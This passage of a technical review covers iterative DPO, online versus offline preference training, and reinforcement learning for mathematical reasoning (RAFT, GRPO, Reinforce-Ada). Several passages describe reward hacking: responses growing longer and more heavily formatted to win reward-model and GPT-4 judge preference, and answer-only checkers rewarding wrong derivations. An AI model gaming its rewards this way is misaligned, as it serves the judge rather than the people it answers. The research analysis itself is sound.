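The recipe's main failure was that responses kept getting longer. In the second version, the average length rose from 1,175 tokens after SFT to 2,157 after three rounds. Dong and colleagues found a weak correlation between length and reward among responses to the same prompt, averaging 0.06 for their reward model and 0.19 for UltraRM-13B. But each round trains on the highest- and lowest-reward responses from many samples, so even a small bias toward length can accumulate.

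Some of the bias probably comes from the preference data. In SHP, which pairs comments from Reddit, the preferred comments are about twice as long as the rejected ones. The team's mixture also includes datasets in which the preferred responses are shorter, such as OpenOrca and Capybara, which may explain why their reward model was less biased than UltraRM-13B.

As a remedy, they subtracted 0.001 points from the reward for every character in the response. A response 1,000 characters longer than another therefore needs a raw reward one point higher to rank equally.

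| Reward used in training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow reward model | 31.3 | 29.1 | 656 |
| The same, with length penalty | 38.1 | 22.1 | 382 |
| UltraRM-13B | 20.7 | 24.3 | 745 |

The penalty cut the average response length by 42%, and scores on the two benchmarks moved in opposite directions. AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length, but the version of Arena-Hard that the team used did not. Dong and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard rewards verbosity. Results for the UltraRM-13B model support this, since it wrote the longest responses and beat the concise model on Arena-Hard despite doing far worse on AlpacaEval 2. But the penalty may also have removed useful detail, and we can't tell how much without human ratings.

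Style affects win rates as well as length, and correcting for length does not remove a judge's bias toward lists and bold type. When asked what gremolata is, the offline model answered in one paragraph, while the iterative model added a numbered list of ingredients, their proportions and advice on serving. Dong and colleagues count such formatting among the main reasons for the iterative model's higher win rates.

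They also warn about overfitting to benchmarks. The risk is especially high here because GPT models supplied most of the reward model's training labels and GPT-4 judged the chat benchmarks. A policy could score well by learning GPT-4's preferences, whether or not people share them.

### Tests by other groups

Early in 2024, Shangmin Guo and others proposed online AI feedback (OAIF), which collects judgements throughout training instead of in a few large rounds. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains that the current policy produces two responses, a separate language model picks the better one, and training uses that pair immediately. The method works with DPO and two similar losses. Dong and colleagues cite the OAIF experiments as extensive evidence that online versions beat offline ones. However, OAIF adds both new responses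 and new judgements, so a gain could come from either.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared an online and an offline method that used the same loss and the same original preference pairs. The offline method trained the policy directly on the pairs. The online method used them to train a preference model, which then labeled fresh responses from the policy. The online method therefore had no extra information about what people prefer. A stronger "golden" preference model judged the results.

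On all four datasets, which covered summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat, the online method generally performed better than the offline method at the same KL divergence from the initial model. Its best performance was also higher, though by less for harmlessness and general chat. Tuning is unlikely to explain the gap, because the team tried many settings for the offline method and only one for the online method. With both methods, performance eventually fell as the policy moved further from the initial model, so fresh sampling did not prevent reward hacking.

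Tang and colleagues then looked for the cause of the gap, and their findings complicate Xiong's coverage argument. Neither the greater diversity of online data nor the quality of the offline responses convincingly explained the gap, and larger policies did not close it. Offline training made the policy better at telling good responses from bad ones but worse at writing good ones. Offline training did improve when its data resembled the initial model's own responses, which fits the success of multi-step RSO in Xiong's 2023 experiment. Tang and colleagues used T5 models that were not state of the art, so the causes may differ in stronger models.

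Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested how fresh the responses have to be, a comparison missing from *RLHF Workflow*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on real user prompts with one fixed reward model and, like RLHFlow, paired the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. In the DPO runs, they varied how many training steps passed before the model generating the responses received the latest weights. They also tested GRPO, which scores each response relative to the others sampled for the same prompt. GPT-4 judged the results below.

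| Method | Steps between updates | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | – | 27.3 | 21.3 |
| Offline DPO | never updated | 53.2 | 38.3 |
| Partly online DPO | 10 | 81.6 | 59.4 |
| Partly online DPO | 5 | 78.7 | 60.7 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 83.1 | 60.1 |
| GRPO | 1 | 75.2 | 55.0 |

Offline DPO achieved a little under half of the gain from online DPO on both benchmarks, while updating the sampling policy every 10 steps achieved nearly all of it. Because the prompts and the reward model were the same, this is strong evidence for sampling from a recent policy, but it also shows that the policy need not be the latest. On mathematics problems, even updating every 100 steps was as good as fully online training.

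The result for chat depends somewhat on the judge. With GPT-4o as the judge, Arena-Hard scores were 38.2 for offline DPO, 43.0 with updates every 10 steps, 49.8 with updates every 5, and 50.4 for online DPO. GRPO scored highest, at 54.3. Part of the gain on AlpacaEval 2 also probably reflects the judge's preferences, since an 8-billion-parameter model is unlikely to be better than GPT-4 on four prompts out of five.

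RLHFlow updated its sampling model much less often. At a batch size of 128, a round took roughly 300 steps at first and 900 by the end. Lanchantin and colleagues did not test chat training with gaps this long between updates. Judging by their results, more frequent, smaller rounds might have worked better.

Other factors matter besides fresh sampling. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes two methods that converge faster by mixing responses from the current policy with responses drawn uniformly. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) argues that DPO-type losses suit online training poorly because they were designed for fixed data, and proposes learning from the size of the reward instead of from pairs. The benefit of fresh sampling can also depend on the judge and the tests. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024) cites comparisons in which PPO, which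 samples as it trains, beat DPO by about 10% with a gold reward model but by only about 1% on average across benchmarks. Offline DPO is a reasonable choice when generating responses is expensive or no good reward model exists, but the controlled experiments give no reason to expect it to match online training.

### Uptake

Salesforce described its model as a research model and also released a more concise variant, *LLaMA-3-8B-SFR-Iterative-DPO-Concise-R*. The reward model has been used more than either the chat model or the pairwise model. Undated Hugging Face pages show about 6,590 recent downloads for the Bradley-Terry reward model and 72 for the pairwise model, according to RLHFlow's *Online RLHF*. They also show 77 downloads in a month for the main chat model. Better chat models soon replaced this one, but other developers can use a reward model with any policy.

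OpenRLHF, an open training library, offers an iterative DPO script with a link to RLHFlow's repository, as its entry on Trendshift shows. RLHFlow's repository had 544 stars on GitHub in June 2026, but its code last changed in December 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*.

Xiong claims that iterative preference learning, like best-of-n fine-tuning, became part of the training behind Llama and Qwen. Meta's and Alibaba's 2024 reports support this as a description of the methods. The Llama 3 report describes six rounds of training with rejection sampling and DPO, using preferences collected on recent models. The Qwen2 report describes DPO on the best and worst of several responses from the current policy, which is almost exactly how RLHFlow pairs responses.

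As with RAFT, the similarity does not show that either company took the method from Xiong. Dong and colleagues say that Llama 2 motivated their mix of old and new data. They also list several other groups that were pairing the best and worst responses at about the same time.

Offline DPO remains in use alongside the online version. The *DPO Training* documentation for verl-omni, an open library for models that handle images and sound, covers online DPO for an image generator and offline DPO on stored preference pairs for Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni. For language models that reason at length, GRPO is now commonly used for online training. RLHFlow's later releases have also moved towards reasoning, specifically mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer and training does not need a learned judge.

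## Reinforcement learning for mathematical reasoning, 2024 to 2026

A verifiable reward is a fixed reward that a program gives for a correct final answer. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, on reasoning models, describes such rewards as unambiguous and free of the reward hacking seen in RLHF. This is mostly right, since the program gives no extra reward for long answers or bold type. But it checks only the final answer, so a wrong derivation that ends in the right number also earns the reward.

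Training with a checker is online even by Guo and Xiong's strict definition, because the checker is the true source of the reward and scores every new response. Scoring takes almost no time, so most of the training time goes to generating responses. In *Reinforce-Ada*, Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters with GRPO, and updating the weights took only 15 of the 102 seconds in each training step.

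### Solving problems with a Python interpreter

Xiong's first large project on mathematics came from an internship at Google DeepMind. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) trained models that could write Python code, read its output and continue reasoning, for up to six turns. In each of three rounds, the model produced 30 attempts at every problem, and the team paired a correct attempt with an incorrect one for DPO. They found that models sometimes ignored an error message and stated a memorized answer, so they removed correct attempts that did this.

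When a model uses a code interpreter to solve a problem, the transcript contains text from both. The DPO loss compares the policy's probabilities with those of a reference model, and the interpreter's output cancels because it has the same probability under both. The team therefore left those tokens out of the loss. Including them would train the model to predict error messages, which does not help it solve problems. The derivation requires the code to determine the output completely. If the model were interacting with a person instead, whose replies vary, an attempt could succeed by luck, and the loss would need a correction that is hard to compute.

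The table gives the percentage of problems that Gemma-1.1-it-7B solved on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 77.5 | 46.1 |
| SFT, then RAFT | 79.2 | 47.3 |
| Iterative DPO, tool output in the loss | 81.7 | 48.9 |
| Multi-turn DPO, reference fixed | 79.9 | 48.0 |
| Multi-turn DPO, reference updated each round | 83.9 | 51.2 |

Gemma-2-it-9B, a stronger model, gained less. Its score rose 2.2 points to 86.3 on GSM8K and 3.5 points to 54.5 on MATH. Leading models now solve nearly all of these problems, so the scores are only of historical interest.

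In the mathematics experiment, updating the reference model every round worked much better than keeping the initial model as the reference, as Xiong's 2023 theory and the chat recipe had done. Xiong and colleagues suggest that moving far from the initial model is safer when the reward can be checked, though it may harm abilities outside mathematics. Their test problems resembled the training problems, so the experiment did not measure that risk.

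### Judging steps and judging oneself

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, which helps show where it went wrong in a way the final answer cannot. RLHFlow has released such models. To label a step without human help, developers can generate several continuations from it and calculate the fraction that reach the right answer. If six of eight continuations succeed after step 3 but only one of eight succeeds after step 4, the scores are 0.75 and 0.125, and the mistake is probably in step 4. The lowest step score can serve as the score of the whole solution. Xiong and colleagues point out that these labels estimate the expected future reward from a given position, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning.

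*Self-rewarding correction for mathematical reasoning* (2025), by Xiong, Hanning Zhang and others, studies models that judge and revise their own solutions. Whether models can do this reliably is disputed. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) also cites a 2024 paper by Huang and others, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*.

### Which part of GRPO matters

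In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO, and many open projects adopted the algorithm. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked whether GRPO was better than simpler methods and, if so, why.

They compared it with RAFT and with Reinforce, a basic policy gradient algorithm from the early 1990s. All three generate n responses to a prompt x and then adjust the policy to raise or lower log π(a|x) for each response a, but they weight the responses differently. A positive weight makes a response more probable, a negative weight makes it less probable, and a weight of zero has no effect. The reward r is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The table shows the weights for n = 4, along with those of Reinforce-Rej, a variant the team proposed.

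| Method | Weight of a response | One right, three wrong | All right | All wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT | 1 if correct, otherwise 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reinforce | r | 1 and −1 | 1 | −1 |
| GRPO | (r − group mean) / group standard deviation | 1.73 and −0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforce-Rej | r, or 0 if all rewards are equal | 1 and −1 | 0 | 0 |

RAFT learns only from successes, while the other methods also learn from failures. GRPO gives a success more weight when it is rare.

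To save time, developers usually make several updates on each batch of responses, so the policy drifts from the one that generated them. Reinforce, GRPO and PPO correct for this by multiplying each token's contribution by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when sampled. They also clip the ratio so that no token has too much influence. The team added both techniques to RAFT and called the result RAFT++.

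They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-base and Llama-3.2-3B-instruct using four responses per problem, with problems drawn from Numina-Math, a collection of about 860,000. The scores are average accuracies on the Math500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen, 7B | Llama, 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8 | – |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
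| Reinforce | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4 | 28.5 |

RAFT++ came within a point of GRPO on both models, although it trains only on correct answers. It learned faster at first, but its progress slowed after about 100 iterations and GRPO overtook it. By then RAFT++ had lost much of its entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's responses are, and a policy that keeps giving similar solutions rarely finds new ones. Raising the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 preserved more variety and improved RAFT++ late in training. Training on wrong answers therefore seems to help mainly by keeping the policy's responses from becoming too similar too early.

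Iterative DPO, the method behind RLHFlow's chat models, came last in the later comparison. In February 2025, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), with Xiong as a project lead, had trained the same Qwen model with iterative DPO and RAFT, using a checker in place of a reward model. *Online-DPO-R1* reports that the iterative DPO model scored 26.7% on AIME 2024 (eight of 30 problems), 76.8% on MATH500, 62.5% on AMC, 30.5% on Minerva Math and 37.9% on OlympiadBench. The project's model card describes both methods as comparable to PPO. In the later comparison, RAFT scored within 0.2 points of PPO on the Qwen model, but iterative DPO was 3.7 points behind. Xiong and colleagues left AIME 2024 out of that comparison because the results were too noisy.

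To find the source of GRPO's advantage over Reinforce, the team added GRPO's components to Reinforce one at a time, using the Llama model. Dropping prompts whose responses were all wrong raised the training reward most, while dropping those with only correct responses did little by itself. Reinforce-Rej, which drops both kinds, gave slightly more reward and steadier entropy. Dividing by the standard deviation then added almost nothing. The team concluded that GRPO's advantage comes mainly from discarding the prompts with only wrong responses. On those prompts, Reinforce lowers the probability of every response, with no correct response to learn from.

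One of their own results does not fit this explanation well. Subtracting the group mean from the rewards also gives every response in a uniform group zero weight, so it should have helped about as much as dropping those prompts. Instead, it did not improve the reward, and it moved the policy further from the initial model. Something else must also matter, perhaps the weights in mixed groups or the size of the updates. The conclusion about GRPO is plausible but not settled, because the ablation used a single small model and measured reward on training problems.

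Other work also supports the broader finding that these algorithms are closely related and produce similar results. *Recent reasoning research*, from the newsletter Interconnects, argued that GRPO is not special, noting that it derives from PPO and weights responses in almost exactly the same way as RLOO, another Reinforce variant.

### The lost signal

Discarding uniform groups, in which every response is correct or every response is wrong, avoids harmful updates, but it also wastes the responses and may leave hard problems unlearned. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, four samples are all wrong with probability 0.95⁴, or about 81%, and GRPO then provides no learning signal. With 32 samples, the probability falls to 0.95³², or about 19%. Similarly, if the model solves a problem 95% of the time, four samples are usually all correct.

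A model can solve many of the problems that it fails in a small number of attempts. In *Reinforce-Ada*, Xiong and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 26.5% of a set of training problems with one attempt each, and 81.3% at least once in 256 attempts. Generating 256 responses to every problem would take far too much compute, and most of the responses would go to problems that need only a few. Xiong worked on two methods that generate more responses for the problems that need them.

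### GVM-RAFT

The method of Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, divides a fixed number of samples among problems so as to make each update as accurate as possible. An update follows an estimate of the gradient, the direction that most improves the objective, and the estimate is noisy when it rests on few correct responses. If problem i has pass rate p (the chance that a response is correct) and gets n samples, its contribution to the variance is at most G²/(pn), where G measures the typical size of the gradient from a correct response. Minimizing the total gives

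n proportional to G/√p

If two problems have the same G, one with a 5% pass rate gets three times as many samples as one with a 45% pass rate. A further term reduces the share of samples for problems the model almost never solves, because their reference answers may be wrong.

The algorithm estimates p and G from a preliminary batch of responses to each problem before it divides the samples. Relying on this batch is its main weakness, because with eight preliminary samples, a problem with a 5% pass rate produces no correct response about two thirds of the time. The algorithm then cannot distinguish it from an impossible problem.

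The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with and without gradient variance minimization (GVM).

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| RAFT++ | 36.42 | 49.06 |
| RAFT++ with GVM | 39.64 | 49.13 |
| GRPO | 38.11 | 49.07 |
| GRPO with GVM | 40.42 | 49.86 |

The improvement was clear on the smaller model and nearly absent on the larger one. Yao and colleagues report that RAFT++ with GVM converged two to four times faster on the smaller model, measured in update steps. The fourfold figure comes from a setting with 32 preliminary samples per problem and an average of 32 more for training. Counting both sets of samples would bring the speedup closer to twofold. The GVM version of RAFT++ also used a looser clipping limit than plain RAFT++, which probably contributed to its gain.

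### Reinforce-Ada

Xiong proposed the idea for Reinforce-Ada and, with Chenlu Ye, developed its main algorithm. Xiong and colleagues released the paper in October 2025 and revised it that December around a new theoretical argument. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average pass rate, so an increase from 1% to 2% on one problem counts as much as an increase from 50% to 51% on another. Reinforce-Ada instead maximizes the average of log p, where p is the pass rate on a problem. This multiplies each problem's gradient by 1/p, which is 20 at a pass rate of 5% and 2 at 50%.

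Multiplying by 1/p does not help if the sample contains no correct response, since there is nothing to multiply. The algorithm therefore samples harder problems more. On average it takes 1/p attempts to get one correct response, so simply continuing until a success appears gives each problem about the right number of samples, with no need to estimate p first. In the main experiments the method worked as follows:

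1. Generate a few responses to every problem in the batch.
2. Stop sampling a problem once it has enough correct responses. The "balanced" version also requires enough wrong ones.
3. Continue with the remaining problems, up to 32 responses each.
4. Estimate each problem's pass rate from all its responses, then keep four for the update, two right and two wrong if possible.

A second version, Reinforce-Ada-Est, estimates the pass rate p from earlier training steps and sets the number of samples in proportion to 1/√p. Because the estimate uses a running record, one batch without a success does not reduce it to zero.

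The same analysis gives a possible reason for GRPO to divide by the standard deviation, a step that had seemed unimportant in the earlier ablation. Maximizing log p and allocating samples to minimize variance gives the weight (r − p)/√(p(1 − p)), whose denominator is the standard deviation of a reward that is either 0 or 1.

The next table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with accuracy averaged over four sets of test problems. DAPO, a method from another research team, discards uniform groups as Reinforce-Rej does, then draws new problems to fill the batch.

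| Method | Accuracy | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 4 samples | 45.3 | 102 |
| GRPO, 8 samples | 46.1 | – |
| GRPO, 16 samples | 47.3 | – |
| DAPO | 45.9 | – |
| Reinforce-Ada, correct responses only | 46.1 | 228 |
| Reinforce-Ada, balanced | 47.6 | 290 |
| Reinforce-Ada-Est | 46.5 | 128 |

The balanced version generated about 8 to 10 responses per problem on average, so the fairest comparison is with GRPO at 8 samples, which it beat by 1.5 points. It also matched GRPO at 16 samples. On the other three models, it beat GRPO at 4 samples by 1.1 to 1.3 points. The gains are consistent but small, and the comparisons on those three models did not include GRPO with more samples.

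The advantage grew when training used only problems that the model had solved once or twice in 16 attempts. On the 1.5B model, the lead over four-sample GRPO rose from 2.3 to 3.6 points. However, both methods ended up less accurate after training on these harder problems than after training on the ordinary set.

Xiong and colleagues report that their method converges up to twice as fast as GRPO. However, their reward curves are plotted against training steps, not time, and each balanced step took 2.8 times as long as a GRPO step on the 1.5B model and 1.6 times as long on the 7B model. If the method needed half as many steps, the 1.5B model would take about 40% longer than with GRPO to reach the same reward, and the 7B model would take about 20% less time. The software waited for the slowest response in every round of sampling, and the team expects a better implementation to be much faster.

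*Effective Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Language Models* describes a way to cut GRPO's training time by 83% without losing accuracy. The method generates a large batch of responses at once, updates the model on smaller portions of that batch, and drops responses whose weights are close to zero.

### Does extra sampling pay?

In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied how best to divide a fixed number of samples among responses per problem, problems per batch and training steps. Their experiments used about 120,000 GPU-hours and three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. With a small budget, few responses per problem and many steps worked best. As the budget grew, the best number of responses per problem rose and then levelled off. With 32 easier problems per batch, it reached 512, and increasing it to 2,048 brought no further benefit. On hard problems, it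 levelled off sooner.

These results support the claim that small samples miss useful signal, but also show that Xiong's main comparisons cover a narrow range of sample sizes. *A Minimalist Approach* used four responses per problem, half the smallest number that Cheng and colleagues tried. With hundreds of responses, uniform groups become rare, so discarding them or searching for a correct response should matter less. Cheng and colleagues gave every problem the same number of responses, so they did not test whether adaptive sampling would do better at large budgets.

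They also removed the KL penalty when training on hard problems, because it made training unstable. The Reinforce-Ada experiments had no KL penalty either. The penalty was central to Xiong's theory for human preferences, where it limits the damage from an unreliable reward model, but it is less necessary when a program checks the answer.

Sampling more answers may also repeat the same mistake. In *ReAPO*, Dao, Morton-Ferguson and colleagues (2026) show the model its failed attempt, tell it that the answer is wrong and ask it to try something else. Harder problems automatically get more attempts, as in Reinforce-Ada, but each retry builds on a failed attempt instead of starting over. Each attempt earns its own reward, so a failed attempt gets no credit when the retry succeeds.

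On Qwen3-0.6B, Dao and colleagues compared this method with GRPO at twice the group size and at twice the number of steps. The method reached the best accuracy of the larger-group run with 39% fewer generated tokens, and that of the longer run with 31% fewer. These results, averaged over eight training runs, are good evidence that directing extra attempts to failed problems can help at equal compute, at least for a very small model. On Qwen3-1.7B, first-attempt accuracy rose modestly, from 11.5% to 13.7% on AIME 2024 and from 72.0% to 72.9% on MATH500.

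There is less evidence outside mathematics. Xiong's team used only mathematics problems in its Reinforce-Ada experiments, citing limited resources. Dao and colleagues also tested models on science questions from GPQA Diamond, where GRPO raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 10.8% to 24.1%. But GPQA normally offers four choices per question, so guessing would score about 25%. The model may simply have learned to give its answers in the required form.
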